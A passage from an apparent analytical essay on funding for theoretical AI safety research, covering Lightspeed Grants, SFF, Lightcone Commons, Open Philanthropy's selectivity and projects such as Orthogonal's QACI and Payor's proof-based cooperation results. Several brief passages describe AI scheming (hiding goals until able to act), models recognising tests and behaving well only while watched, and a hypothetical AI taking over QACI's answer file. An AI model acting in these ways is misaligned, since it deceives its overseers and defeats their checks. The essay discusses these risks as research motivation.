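Lightspeed planned further rounds but never held a second. The first was expensive. Lightcone paid five evaluators $20,000 each and spent about eight months of staff time on the round. Much of that time was Habryka's. He took no salary, but he valued his time at around $700,000 a year to the organisation. He later estimated that Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to run Lightspeed again.

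Lightcone had asked Open Philanthropy to pay for development and operations, but not for the grants themselves. According to Habryka, after six months of delays Open Philanthropy said it would fund only the work on LessWrong, before he had explained his plans or said what they would cost. Conversations with its staff, and with people close to them, also gave him the impression that they considered SFF and Lightspeed a waste of time. He thought leaving the cost to Tallinn was "not a crazy decision", but it was a substantial part of why he stopped.

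Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation was Open Philanthropy's main funder, replied to him publicly. Moskovitz also wanted more donors in the field. He regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility for it.

FTX's lawsuit against Lightcone made things harder still. As Habryka put it, giving away millions of dollars did not go well with being sued.

Lightspeed ended because nobody would pay the people who ran it. It did not lack projects or grant money, since applicants had asked for many times the available money and Tallinn had nearly doubled the budget. Regranting needs fewer paid staff because Manifund's regrantors worked unpaid and the staff did only basic checks.

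### Habryka's complaints about SFF

SFF kept running the S-Process after Lightspeed ended, and by 2026 it held one round a year. Habryka was proud to have helped build the process, but he told Chen that SFF had become too cautious and too attached to its own rules.

One complaint was that applicants had to give overlapping answers in several forms and a separate document, and could lose their chance of a grant by forgetting one of them. They also had to explain why they needed money quickly, even if they did not, because SFF generally required a speculation grant before it would consider anyone for the main round. Chen, who had applied, had never seen a more complicated application process.

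Habryka also disliked SFF's restrictions on what it would fund. By his account, it had adopted a permanent ban on applicants who did anything that looked like advocating violence, which could include a joke told by a fictional character. In 2026 SFF stopped speculation grants to advocacy groups after about 25 of them had been led to expect the money. He guessed this delayed between $3 million and $10 million.

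His most important complaint for theory was that SFF expected every evaluator to read every application. He saw no reason why someone who knew nothing about biological defence should have to look at proposals on it. Someone involved in running SFF's rounds later corrected part of this, saying that evaluators only had to become familiar with each application, not assess it in depth, and that they could now admit applicants who had no speculation grant.

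Even a quick look at every application takes up much of an evaluator's time. Zvi reports that SFF's 2026 round had more than 200 applications left after a first filter and that evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours on them, or about nine minutes each. He has consistently spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times as much. In 2026 he already knew many of the applicants and still felt short of time. He remained positive about SFF but thought the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications. Nine minutes is far too little to understand an unfamiliar mathematical framework, so an evaluator would have to rely on references or on what they already knew.

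### Lightcone Commons

Habryka returned to grantmaking in the summer of 2026. His announcement, *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka 2026), describes a platform that uses the S-Process but holds a round every three months. Applicants answer four basic questions, and an application that misses one round goes into the next. The platform also brought in recent applications from Manifund and the LTFF, so a theorist who had applied to either could receive money without applying again.

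Evaluators can now review only the applications in areas they know, and they do not have to attend meetings. Applicants do not need a speculation grant first. Zvi, who joined the first round as an evaluator, planned to skip most projects outside his main interests. A specialist in agent foundations could therefore spend all 30 hours on a dozen theory proposals instead of skimming 200 applications.

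When several people wanted to fund the same project, Lightspeed split the overlapping amount equally among them. Lightcone Commons now splits it in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose A has $100,000, B has $300,000, and both want to give $40,000 to the same project. Under Lightspeed's rule, each would pay $20,000. Under the new rule, A pays $10,000 and B pays $30,000, which leaves A another $10,000 for projects that only A likes. This should help a theory specialist with a small budget.

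Lightcone Commons charges funders 5% on top of their grants to try to solve the problem that ended Lightspeed. The platform keeps 3%, and the evaluators receive 2% of what they direct. On a round of Lightspeed's size, the fees would total about $480,000, close to what Habryka said a year of Lightspeed would cost.

Because the evaluators' fee grows with the amount of money they direct, it may reward them for persuading donors rather than for being right about theorems. Someone who directs $3 million earns $60,000, while a specialist who sends $300,000 to theorists earns $6,000. The smaller fee may still be decent pay for the 40 hours or more that a new evaluator needs.

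For urgent cases, funders can appoint "direct grantors", who make grants on their own, as Lightspeed's venture grantors did. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round supports it, the first $10,000 from the round goes back into that grantor's budget. The grantor loses the money only if the round's evaluators and funders disagree with the choice. This should make grantors more willing to back a theorist early, if they expect at least one evaluator to like the work later. Habryka expected few direct grants in the first round.

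Lightcone Commons has also gone further than Lightspeed towards attracting other donors. Habryka's tentative list for the first round included $10 million from Tallinn, if others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. The LTFF and the ARM Fund, which also works on AI risk, planned to give about $2 million each, and two anonymous donors planned to give at least $5 million between them. Any donor could still withdraw, and Habryka expected the round to give away $15 million to $25 million.

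Applications closed on 23 August 2026, and Habryka aimed to announce the recommendations around 23 October. By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided. Some grantees may not have had the money by then, because funders have two months to pay after they commit. If funders committed around the planned date, some payments could arrive as late as the end of December.

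It is also unconfirmed whether any of these first grants went to theory. The choice of evaluators was promising for theory, since they included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) counts both among the most important thinkers on corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI system that lets people correct it.

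Max Harms runs a small fund for such research. In September he announced $48,000 in prizes, including $14,000 for Rubi Hudson's work on designing goals that allow later changes. He also planned to make very small grants to corrigibility projects through Lightcone Commons.

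## The case for larger funders being selective about theory

Open Philanthropy funded agent foundations years before Manifund and Lightspeed existed. In 2016 it gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had until then worked mainly on agent foundations. It made the grant "despite our strong reservations about MIRI's research". Its staff found the work especially hard to evaluate, so they arranged reviews of five recent papers and results that MIRI considered among its best.

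According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), technical advisers thought MIRI's research had limited potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research. The reviewers agreed that it would probably be little use if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) within 20 years. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI anyway, partly because MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values early on and its research might improve.

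Open Philanthropy then gave MIRI much more. It recommended $3.75 million over three years in 2017, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page for 2019 records another $2.65 million over two years. With the earlier grant, these total about $6.9 million. All three grants were for general support, so MIRI did not have to spend them all on theory, but a funder that refused agent foundations on principle would be unlikely to have made them.

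The advisers' objection depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 10% or more. Slow theoretical work could still be useful if transformative AI took longer than that. Coefficient Giving now thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years, so if the advisers were right, the case for agent foundations is weaker than it was in 2016.

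### Too few people to judge the work

In 2023 Open Philanthropy's staff mostly attributed its slowness to a lack of staff. In a public Q&A that September, Asya Bergal, who worked there and also chaired the LTFF, wrote that Ajeya Cotra was the only person there working full-time on technical safety grants. Open Philanthropy had no open call for such research, and Cotra had put one off because she could not have kept up with the applications. Bergal warned readers not to assume that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it.

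Cotra planned to choose subjects before choosing people. In *New roles on my team*, an announcement from October 2023, she wrote that her team wanted to identify the technical research that would most help reduce AI risk, then build up those fields through grants. A regrantor, by contrast, can start with a person and fund whatever that person wants to try. Cotra's approach makes it easier to build a field in which researchers check each other's work, but it is harder on a lone theorist whose subject no funder has chosen.

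Open Philanthropy did not explain in any of these 2023 statements which kinds of theory it would avoid, or why. It would be a mistake to assume that the doubts from 2016, or the criteria it published in 2025, reflect its views in 2023.

Peter Favaloro, who took over from Cotra in late 2024, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back technical funding. But he wrote that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they had missed, they were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found. This is probably the best evidence that they had missed little by being selective. It is less convincing for theory, where a good project may look like one person with a half-formed idea. Robert Long's project, for example, was not shovel-ready until Becker persuaded him to ask for money.

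Berger was more self-critical. Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, and in retrospect he thought this was "too slow". He blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. He also thought his organisation had been slow to notice that better AI models were making technical research more useful, because researchers could now test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real models. His admission therefore supports the case for funding experiments much more than the case for funding theory.

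### What a small grant costs

Zhang guessed that Open Philanthropy made about as many grants in this area as the LTFF, but that each was 10 to 20 times as large. In the same discussion, Habryka said that Open Philanthropy was not set up to handle the LTFF's volume of grants on top of its own.

Suppose a funder wants to give away $40 million in five months. At $38,000 each, the LTFF's average, that takes about 1,050 grants. If each grant needs the seven hours that Becker spent, the funder needs eight or nine full-time staff. At $500,000 each, it takes only 80 grants, and a team of fewer than four could spend a total of 40 hours on each. Making larger grants therefore lets the funder examine each one much more closely with half as many staff.

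One solution is to pay someone else to make the small grants. Open Philanthropy did this through the LTFF, and in 2023 it switched from funding the LTFF directly to matching other people's donations. Open Philanthropy also made some small grants itself. Its 2025 grant list includes $18,548 to the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and $20,000 for hackathon prizes. SecureBio received a second grant on the same list, and a small payment to an organisation the staff already know takes less checking than a first grant to a stranger.

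### What the 2025 request invited

Open Philanthropy explained its preferences in most detail in early 2025, when it invited applications for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* asked for an initial 300 words and promised a reply within two weeks. Open Philanthropy would then decide roughly two months after receiving a full proposal. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

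The request listed 21 research areas. It marked eight as favourites and warned that three would face a high bar. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, the accompanying guide, describes what it wanted in each. These areas had room for theory:

| Area | Status | Theoretical work invited | What applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour | Favourite | Calculating the chance of an output too rare to find by sampling | Preferably, tests in which sampling can still give the right answer |
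| Inductive biases | Ordinary | Why networks generalise, when scheming might arise, how structure forms in training | Assumptions that hold for real networks |
| Toy models | Ordinary | Small networks that are easy to analyse mathematically | A link to language models |
| Conceptual clarity about AI risk | High bar | What agents are, which superintelligent minds would be stable, how goals differ from beliefs | Deep knowledge of earlier work |
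| New "moonshots" | High bar | Entirely new ways of aligning superintelligence | A record of progress on hard problems with little feedback |

An inductive bias is a training method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. An AI is scheming when it hides its real goals until it can act on them. The guide names singular learning theory in this area and invites work on how real deep learning differs from the idealised case the theory describes. It also cites research by Jesse Hoogland and colleagues on how structure develops during training. Hoogland's organisation, Timaeus, is on the 2025 grant list with $1,557,000.

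Agent foundations was on the list, but with a warning. None of the 21 areas was specifically about decision theory or corrigibility, and the request gave no separate reason for leaving them out. It did say that the choice of areas was biased towards what the evaluators knew, and that the funder would support some work outside those areas. But every project had to study large language models or produce insights that could plausibly apply to them.

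### Results that other people can check

Open Philanthropy's favourite theoretical problem in the guide, estimating how often a model will produce a rare dangerous output, shows what kind of theory it wanted. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, testing it on a million random inputs will almost certainly reveal nothing, but a company with billions of users might still encounter the behaviour. One proposed method records the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to it, and uses that distribution to estimate how often the dangerous output should occur.

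Researchers can test such a method on more common outputs. If a harmless output occurs once in 100,000 inputs, ten million samples will contain about 100 examples, which is enough to estimate the true rate to within about 10%. Anyone can then compare the method's estimate with the count. These tests can expose a bad method early and publicly, though a method that passes many of them could still fail on outputs that occur once in a billion inputs.

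For work on inductive biases, Open Philanthropy similarly wanted researchers to check that real networks do not commonly violate their claims. It preferred tests in toy models first and in language models as soon as possible. If an experiment could answer a question about today's models, the guide recommended running it instead of theorising.

Open Philanthropy did not think experiments would always be enough. People trust rockets and nuclear power plants partly because tested theories explain how they work, and Open Philanthropy wanted something similar for AI. It expected many current safety methods to fail on systems much more capable than people. Researchers cannot try every possible input, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. These are good arguments for funding theory, including theory that nobody can check yet.

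### When a funder cannot tell good theory from bad

The guide gave two reasons for its high bar on foundational work about agency. The subject's intellectual appeal had long been "out of proportion to its tractability", and "we may lack the expertise" to recognise useful proposals. It used the same words about designing more transparent AI systems, which is mostly engineering, so its concerns weren't limited to theory.

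The lack of expertise seems the stronger reason. Suppose one in ten theory proposals is useful, and one in ten experimental proposals. An evaluator who knows experiments well accepts 80% of the useful proposals and 10% of the others, so about 47% of the accepted projects are useful. The same evaluator is nearly guessing about theory, and accepts 60% of the useful proposals and 40% of the others, so only about 14% of the accepted projects are useful. If all projects cost the same, a useful theory project has to be worth more than three times as much as a useful experiment to justify funding theory over experiments.

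These numbers are invented, but they show why a funder might sensibly avoid theory even if it thinks good theory is valuable. They also support regranting. An evaluator who understands the theory could do as well as the one who understands experiments, so the large funder only needs to find that person. This may not be easy, because the funder has to judge how good the evaluator is.

Open Philanthropy did fund some theory far from everyday work on language models. In 2025 it recommended $1,650,000 over three years to the University of Texas at Austin for research led by computer scientist Scott Aaronson, on topics where AI safety meets computational complexity theory. Complexity theory studies how much time, memory and other resources a computer needs to solve a problem. Open Philanthropy gave complexity theory no area of its own in the 2025 request, though in the guide it did invite related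 work on what networks can easily learn.

The grant is more than 16 times as large as the $100,400 that Lightspeed recommended for "Jha Agent Foundations Research". A university group is also much easier for a large funder to support than a lone researcher. The university can employ staff and students, and many complexity theorists can check a proof without knowing anything about AI safety. They may not be able to tell whether the theorem matters for safety, so Open Philanthropy still had to judge that itself.

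### The LTFF had willing judges and too little money

The LTFF did fund individual theorists, including Kosoy. Habryka explained in the September 2023 session that one fund manager usually evaluated a grant and the chair then checked it. This made the LTFF quite similar to a regranting programme, since a theorist mainly needed one manager who liked the work. Zhang described cases where one manager thought a research project might help save the world and others thought it was useless.

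The fund gave financial reasons for raising its bar and did not single out theory. Daniel Eth, another grantmaker there, thought the higher bar was also slowing decisions, because the borderline projects were now better and managers spent longer deciding between them.

A theorist who heard nothing from Open Philanthropy and got a rejection from the LTFF in 2023 could therefore have learned very little about the quality of their research. Open Philanthropy might not have had time to look at it, and the LTFF might have liked the project but been unable to fund it.

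### Larger and faster grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving now makes decisions faster. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In 2024, the organisation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building the field, and in 2025 it committed $351 million. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

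One of its examples is close to theory. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, wanted to start an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million 12 days after the first conversation. Manifund promised in 2023 that most of its grants would take less than two weeks, so the largest funder can now be about as fast as a regrantor, at least up to approval.

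But Tsimerman was already a well-known researcher. The other examples include more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million for Epoch AI. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving for rigorous alignment research. A large funder could easily find these people and groups, and they could use millions of dollars.

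Coefficient Giving says staff time is still the main limit on its work, and it expects to keep rejecting good proposals. When staff time is the limit, having more money can make small grants less attractive. A grantmaker who took 40 hours to assess a $10 million grant would direct $250,000 per hour, compared with about $5,400 per hour for a $38,000 grant that took seven hours. The small grant would have to do about 46 times as much good per dollar to be an equally good use of the grantmaker's time.

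Coefficient Giving has also tried to reach people without an organisation. It launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start ambitious AI safety projects, and the 2025 request pointed individuals towards a separate career development programme open to people at any stage. A theorist who wants to found an institute probably has a better chance of getting funded than in 2023, but someone who wants a year's salary to work on an odd definition may not be much better off unless one of the newly enlarged organisations hires them.

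### Should grantmaking be a full-time job?

In his 2026 conversation with Chen, Habryka argued that Coefficient Giving's approach has a deeper problem, which is that people who only make grants lose touch with the work they are judging. He would not want to fund work in a field where he had never done good work himself. He thinks Open Philanthropy used to do better because many of its grantmakers were also researchers who published their ideas, and that Coefficient Giving has stopped doing this. Chen mostly agreed, and gave this as a reason for regranting.

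Habryka had a stake in the question, since Open Philanthropy had declined to fund Lightspeed and he was about to launch Lightcone Commons. In the same conversation, he argued that his own work on LessWrong had a shorter path to good outcomes than solving mathematical problems related to AI safety, so he was not giving theory special treatment.

The best reply is the experience of the LTFF, which relied mostly on part-time grantmakers. In 2023 Zhang estimated that applicants waited about two months on average, although the fund's website promised an answer within eight weeks. Caleb Parikh, who led the organisation that ran the fund, defended it by saying that it had assessed more than 1,000 applications in 16 months with very low overheads, and he doubted that other funders were faster. Still, Bergal thought the LTFF should go back to fixed rounds if it could not soon hire more full-time staff,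 especially a full-time chair. Similarly, Manifund's busiest regrantors left much of their money unspent until December.

Full-time grantmakers can also compare hundreds of projects and learn from their own mistakes. Berger reports that Open Philanthropy's staff predict the main outcomes of their grants and keep track of those predictions. This should help more with experiments than with agent foundations, where a grantmaker may have changed jobs before anyone knows whether the prediction was right.

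A full-time grantmaker also doesn't have to be an outsider. Zhang wanted the LTFF's next chair to understand alignment deeply, without necessarily being one of its best scientists. Jake Mendel, one of the two Coefficient Giving grantmakers who recommended funding Redwood, had co-written mathematical research that the 2025 guide cites. Someone like Mendel can probably judge related work for years after leaving research. Habryka's worry is more serious for a theory that is changing quickly, or one that nobody on the staff has worked on.

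His complaint about published reasoning is harder to answer. The 2025 guide explained in detail what Open Philanthropy wanted, but said much less about why Open Philanthropy chose particular grantees. In 2016, Open Philanthropy published its doubts about MIRI and the results of its reviews alongside a $500,000 grant. Good Ventures' page on Aaronson's $1.65 million grant has only two sentences, which give the amount, length, subject and programme. Becker published more reasoning for his $7,200 grant to Long.

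## Which theory projects Lightspeed Grants paid for

Good Ventures spent only two sentences on Aaronson's grant, but that is more than Lightspeed published about most of the theorists it funded. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for late 2023, most of them appear as a surname, a few words and an amount. Six of Lightspeed's entries look like theory proper:

| Entry | Recommended | Of which first tranche | Subject |
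|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $493,000 | $438,000 | A mathematical goal for a very powerful AI |
| Hebbar Cognition Theory | $269,200 | $203,200 | Idealised goal-directed reasoning |
| Payor Alignment Research | $266,000 | $210,000 | Agents that reason by proof |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | $100,400 | $85,400 | Known only from the label |
| Fox Agency Research | $32,500 | $31,500 | Known only from the label |
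| Agency Foundations Hackathon | $9,000 | $9,000 | Known only from the label |
| Total | $1,170,100 | $977,100 | |

These grants make up about 12% of the $9.62 million that Lightspeed recommended, and almost nine-tenths of their total went to Orthogonal, Hebbar and Payor. Orthogonal's $493,000 was the largest recommendation in the round, followed by $472,577 for FAR AI, a larger safety research organisation.

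Theory received about 17% of the first tranche, when money was scarce, and only 5% of the second. At least one evaluator therefore seems to have ranked theorists near the top. The first tranche had already covered most of what the evaluators wanted to give these six, so the drop doesn't show that they lost interest in theory.

### Sorting the vaguer labels

Six more entries either mix theory with experiments or support theorists. They are the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER, $339,900), the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS, $231,500), "Shard Theory Model Internals" ($116,500), "Shai Interpretability Research" ($75,500), "Carroll Developmental Interpretability" ($50,900) and Timaeus ($29,400). Including them brings the total to $2.01 million, or 21% of the round.

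ALTER is an Israeli nonprofit that has supported Vanessa Kosoy's research. Kosoy received some Lightspeed money but has no entry of her own, so it probably came through ALTER. She works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should learn and act when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the survey for which Gavin Leech had raised money on Manifund, estimates that three people worked full-time on her programme and lists four pieces of research from that year and a set of introductory lectures. ACS studies how agents combine into larger agents, as people do when they form a company. Both organisations received general support, so they could have spent some of the money on other things.

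Shard theory treats a mind's goals as a collection of separate influences, each active only in some situations. The grant for it is a doubtful case because, according to the same survey, the theory's followers had mostly turned to experiments by 2024. Leaving that grant out reduces the wider share to just under 20%. The Shai entry's label doesn't mention theory, but the recipient is probably Adam Shai, in which case the work uses language models to test a mathematical theory of prediction and belongs in the mixed group.

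This section excludes three grants whose labels sound more theoretical than the work was. "Dupuis Cyborg Cognition" ($87,000) matches Nicholas Kees Dupuis, who builds tools that help researchers think together with language models. Thibodeau and Pope, who each received a grant for "Alignment Research", were working on ways to measure how a model's behaviour drifts as it trains on its own output.

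These figures could also be too low. "Carey AI Safety Research" ($191,000) might be Ryan Carey's work, which uses causal diagrams to determine what an agent has an incentive to do, but the surname alone isn't enough to tell. "Wang AI Safety Research" ($244,500) is just as hard to identify. If both grants were for theory, theory proper would rise to about 17% of the round and the wider group to about 25%.

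### Orthogonal's $713,000

Tamsin Leake, an independent researcher with LTFF funding, founded Orthogonal in Europe in 2023. Orthogonal said in its launch announcement that it expected "significant progress on ambitious alignment within short timelines" (months to years). It wanted to hire more agent foundations researchers and was looking for money.

Lightspeed recommended $438,000 for Orthogonal in the first tranche and $55,000 in the second, which make up the $493,000 in the table. Orthogonal had also received a $275,000 speculation grant through SFF. According to a footnote to the table, that grant replaced both Lightspeed's second tranche and any grant from SFF's own round, which recommended none. Orthogonal was therefore due $713,000 in all, from the first tranche and the speculation grant.

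SFF's zero was not necessarily a rejection. Its evaluators knew what Lightspeed had already recommended, and may have thought Orthogonal had enough.

The footnote is easy to miss. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* puts the publicly announced funding for Orthogonal's main project at $55,000, which matches the second tranche, the one part that Orthogonal was not supposed to receive separately. A reader relying on that figure would think the project had cost less than a tenth of what it did. $713,000 would pay three people, roughly Orthogonal's size in 2023, about $79,000 a year for three years.

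### How QACI would work

Orthogonal's main project was a proposal called QACI, short for "question-answer counterfactual interval". If people tell an AI to help humanity flourish, the AI has to work out what those words mean, and its interpretation may shift as it learns more. So Orthogonal wanted a goal made entirely of mathematics. Researchers would first write a formal goal that led to a good world when an AI pursued it, for which QACI is a candidate, and then design an AI that pursued whatever formal goal it received.

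Nobody knows how to write human values as a formula. QACI instead defines the goal as whatever a particular person would have written if someone had asked her for it. Call her Ana. She knows how the whole scheme works, and it goes like this:

1. Ana's computer generates an enormous file of random data, called the question, and shows it to her. The data mean nothing, but no other file is likely to match them, so they identify this computer at this moment.
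2. Ana has a fixed interval, perhaps a day, to write a file of the same size, called the answer.
3. Somebody starts an AI whose goal refers to both files. The AI must act on the answer Ana would have written if the question file had contained a readable request, such as "What should the AI's goal be?", in place of the random data.
4. Ana never actually receives that request. The AI has to estimate her reply from what it can learn about her and the world, rather as a historian might estimate how a general would have responded to an order that never arrived.
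5. The imagined Ana does not have to finish in one day. She can reply with a formula that refers to another imagined interval, in which the question file contains her notes so far. The next Ana reads the notes, adds to them and passes them on, until one of them writes down a final goal.

The AI only has to make good guesses about where this chain ends, without simulating every Ana in it, and it can improve those guesses over time.

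Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, published a mathematical version in June 2023. Much of it concerns what it means to replace one file in the universe and leave everything else alone. They describe the state of the world as ω and look for two programs, f and g. The program f separates ω into the question file q and everything else, τ. The program g combines τ with a replacement file q′ to make an alternative world ω′:

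f(ω) = (q, τ)  and  g(q′, τ) = ω′

If the world were just the digits 011011010 and the file were the first four, f would split them into 0110 and 11010. To replace the file with 1001, g would join 1001 to 11010 and get 100111010. In the real universe, f would have to find the memory of a particular laptop in a complete description of physics. Many pairs of programs might appear to do this, so the definition gives more weight to simple pairs that run quickly. It also favours alternative worlds that share more of their past with the real one.

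The next step in the definition is to trace the alternative world forwards and find Ana's answer. A valid answer must begin with a signature, a long string of digits computed from the question and answer together. The signature is designed to take a lot of computation, apparently so that a program searching for the answer cannot easily invent one. One reader saw no purpose for the signature and complained that the post was "heavy on math but light on explaining".

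Since the AI cannot be certain which universe it is in or where the files are, the last step combines many hypotheses. In simplified form, the score of an action a is

Score(a) = the sum over all hypotheses h of w(h) × u_h(a)

where w(h) is the weight of hypothesis h, and u_h(a) is the score between 0 and 1 that Ana's answer gives to a if h is true. The AI looks for an action with a high score, and its operators carry that action out. Leake and Persson were not sure that averaging was right. They considered a bargaining rule instead, so that hypotheses with opposed goals would have less power to threaten one another.

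### Where the plan could fail

Even a perfect formal goal would be little use yet, because developers do not know how to make a powerful AI reliably pursue a formula. They can reward a model for behaving well, but that does not let them choose its goal. One critic thought the hard part was building such an AI, not deciding what to do with it. Leake disagreed, and asked how anyone who had such an AI would use it to save the world. The critic answered that by the time developers could build one, research on corrigibility would probably have found better options. Leake's question is a fair defence of working on the goal first, but even if QACI succeeded completely, developers would still need a way to make an AI pursue that goal.

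The averaging is a more specific weakness. Suppose the correct hypothesis has a weight of 0.7 and gives action A a score of 0.9 and action B a score of 0.65. A false hypothesis with a weight of 0.3 gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1. A totals 0.63 and B totals 0.455 + 0.3 = 0.755, so the AI chooses B, although the real Ana would have preferred A.

Some false hypotheses of this kind could be deliberate deceptions. Short programs can describe whole universes, some of which might contain intelligent beings who want to influence AIs elsewhere. These beings could copy Ana's question file and attach answers that suited them. Leake and Persson tried to exclude such copies by choosing the matching world closest in time to where the file should be. Leake still considered the problem central a year later.

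The long chain of Anas creates another risk. If each interval has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a chain of a million intervals has only about a 37% chance of avoiding any failure. Ana might die in an accident during one interval, or save a corrupted file that the AI reads as a command. Leake suggested asking a thousand slightly different Anas at each step and ignoring garbled replies, which should deal with isolated accidents. It would not help much if a persuasive bad idea spread through the notes, or if somebody in an imagined world built a dangerous AI that took over the answer file. Leake had no real solution to either problem and mostly hoped they were unlikely.

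QACI also gives the AI whatever goals Ana happens to have. A commenter on Orthogonal's plan pointed out that if the people in the interval wanted as many diamonds as possible, the AI would make diamonds. A good outcome depends on Ana's judgement, and on whether she could solve alignment with unlimited days but only one file to carry her thoughts from each day to the next. The AI also has to act before it knows its final goal. Leake expected it to avoid damage because Ana would probably dislike it, but another reader worried that the AI would be too cautious to do anything.

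Mathematicians can check whether the formulas are consistent, but consistency would not show that f and g identify the right laptop, or that ω′ is the world anyone had in mind when they imagined a different question. Leake accepted that the definition might locate the wrong thing. An evaluator in 2023 could not have settled whether it did by reading the proposal more carefully.

### What Orthogonal published

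Most of the mathematics came out before Lightspeed made its decisions, so an evaluator could have read much of the work first. The formal version appeared in June 2023, while applications were open. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* presents the same ideas as a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series. Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan* is an index of the related posts, whose topics range from locating files to the ethics behind the goal.

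Much less has appeared since. Leake posted a couple of short essays on AI strategy and then, in August 2024, *epistemic states as a potential benign prior*, which deals with the false hypotheses described above. A standard way to predict Ana is to search for simple programs that behave like her, and some of those programs may contain the scheming beings. Leake suggested modelling Ana's beliefs directly. The AI would track how probable Ana considers various statements, including mathematical ones she has not worked out. She might be certain that 2 + 2 = 4 and unsure whether 8,051 is prime, even though logic settles both. Ana would make claims about her own behaviour as she talked to the AI, and the AI would use them to narrow down what she would say next.

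This approach is worth exploring because it avoids the search through programs that causes the trouble. But the post is only a sketch. Leake called its formulas "mostly pseudomath" and admitted to being bad at mathematics, adding that nobody else seemed willing to write it. Leake also noticed that one of the proposed rules came close to bringing the search back. A commenter asked what would happen if Ana were badly wrong about something important, and the sketch does not seem to answer this.

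That was the only output for QACI that *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* listed for the year. In April 2026 it was still the latest post on Leake's LessWrong account, carado. In March 2026 Orthogonal's donation page still had almost the same text as Leake's 2023 launch announcement, including the forecast of significant progress within months to years. It is unclear whether anyone still works on QACI full-time.

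Some of Orthogonal's work may be private, since it planned from the start to be careful with ideas that could help people build more powerful AI and considered unlisted posts a reasonable default. Even so, one sketch and two essays are not much public research for $713,000, and Orthogonal does not seem to have published an explanation of what it learned or why the posts stopped. An explanation could have helped other theorists even if Orthogonal had concluded that QACI does not work.

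### Payor's proofs

"Payor Alignment Research" is a theory project. The recipient appears to be James Payor, whose website lists work on corrigibility and on agents that decide what to do by proving things about one another.

His best-known result concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Earlier researchers had used Löb's theorem to show that such programs can cooperate, even though the condition looks circular. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

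Payor found this unsatisfying as a model of choice. He wanted a rule closer to "cooperate if you can prove that the others would cooperate if you did". Let x mean "everyone cooperates" and □x mean "x is provable". His rule guarantees that if □(□x → x), then x. The proof that everyone cooperates is short:

1. If x is true, then □x → x is true too, because a statement of the form "if P, then x" holds whenever x does.
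2. Anyone with a proof of x can therefore turn it into a proof of □x → x. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
3. The rule gives □(□x → x) → x. Combining this with step 2 gives □x → x.
4. Step 3 has just proved □x → x, so that statement is provable, which is to say □(□x → x).
5. By the rule again, x.

No step of the argument uses Löb's theorem. A logician can check it in a few minutes, so Payor's mathematical skill is much easier to assess than Leake's. But the safety researcher Andrew Critch wrote up the result in early 2023, before Lightspeed opened, so the grant cannot have paid for it.

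A later result, Payor's (2025) *Working through a small tiling result*, is closer to the question of how an AI could safely trust its successors. It concerns an agent that acts only when it can prove an action safe, and that has to decide whether to let an identical copy make tomorrow's decisions. The agent could trust the copy by reasoning that the copy will act only on proofs and that whatever the copy proves is true. But Löb's theorem rules this out, because a consistent system cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. In a simple version of the problem, Payor avoids this obstacle by having the agent prove that there will be safety proofs in the future, without trying to prove safety directly. He acknowledged that somebody had suggested the same idea 13 years earlier, and he asked readers for references and discussion.

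Payor has spent most of 2025 and 2026 on a programming language for software that comes with proofs. In such a language, a programmer can state that a function sorts a list, and the computer checks a proof that it does. SFF's 2026 list includes this work, so Payor still received funding after Lightspeed ended, though for a more practical project. His website does not connect any result with Lightspeed's $266,000. Compared with Orthogonal, he has at least continued to produce results that other people can check and use.

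### Hebbar and the smaller grants

Lightspeed Grants gave Vivek Hebbar $269,200 for "Hebbar Cognition Theory". He had worked with Thomas Kwa and Peter Barnett on the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to new kinds of problem while its good behaviour does not. Their project gradually became a search for facts true of any mind that chooses actions for their consequences. If some dangerous habits follow from that kind of reasoning alone, changing the training data might not remove them.

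The project's main public output in 2023 was a post-mortem. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* does not list this line of work among its theoretical programmes. The grant has no public description, so it is unclear what Lightspeed's money produced. The earlier collaboration may have ended before the money arrived, and Hebbar may have used the grant for something else.

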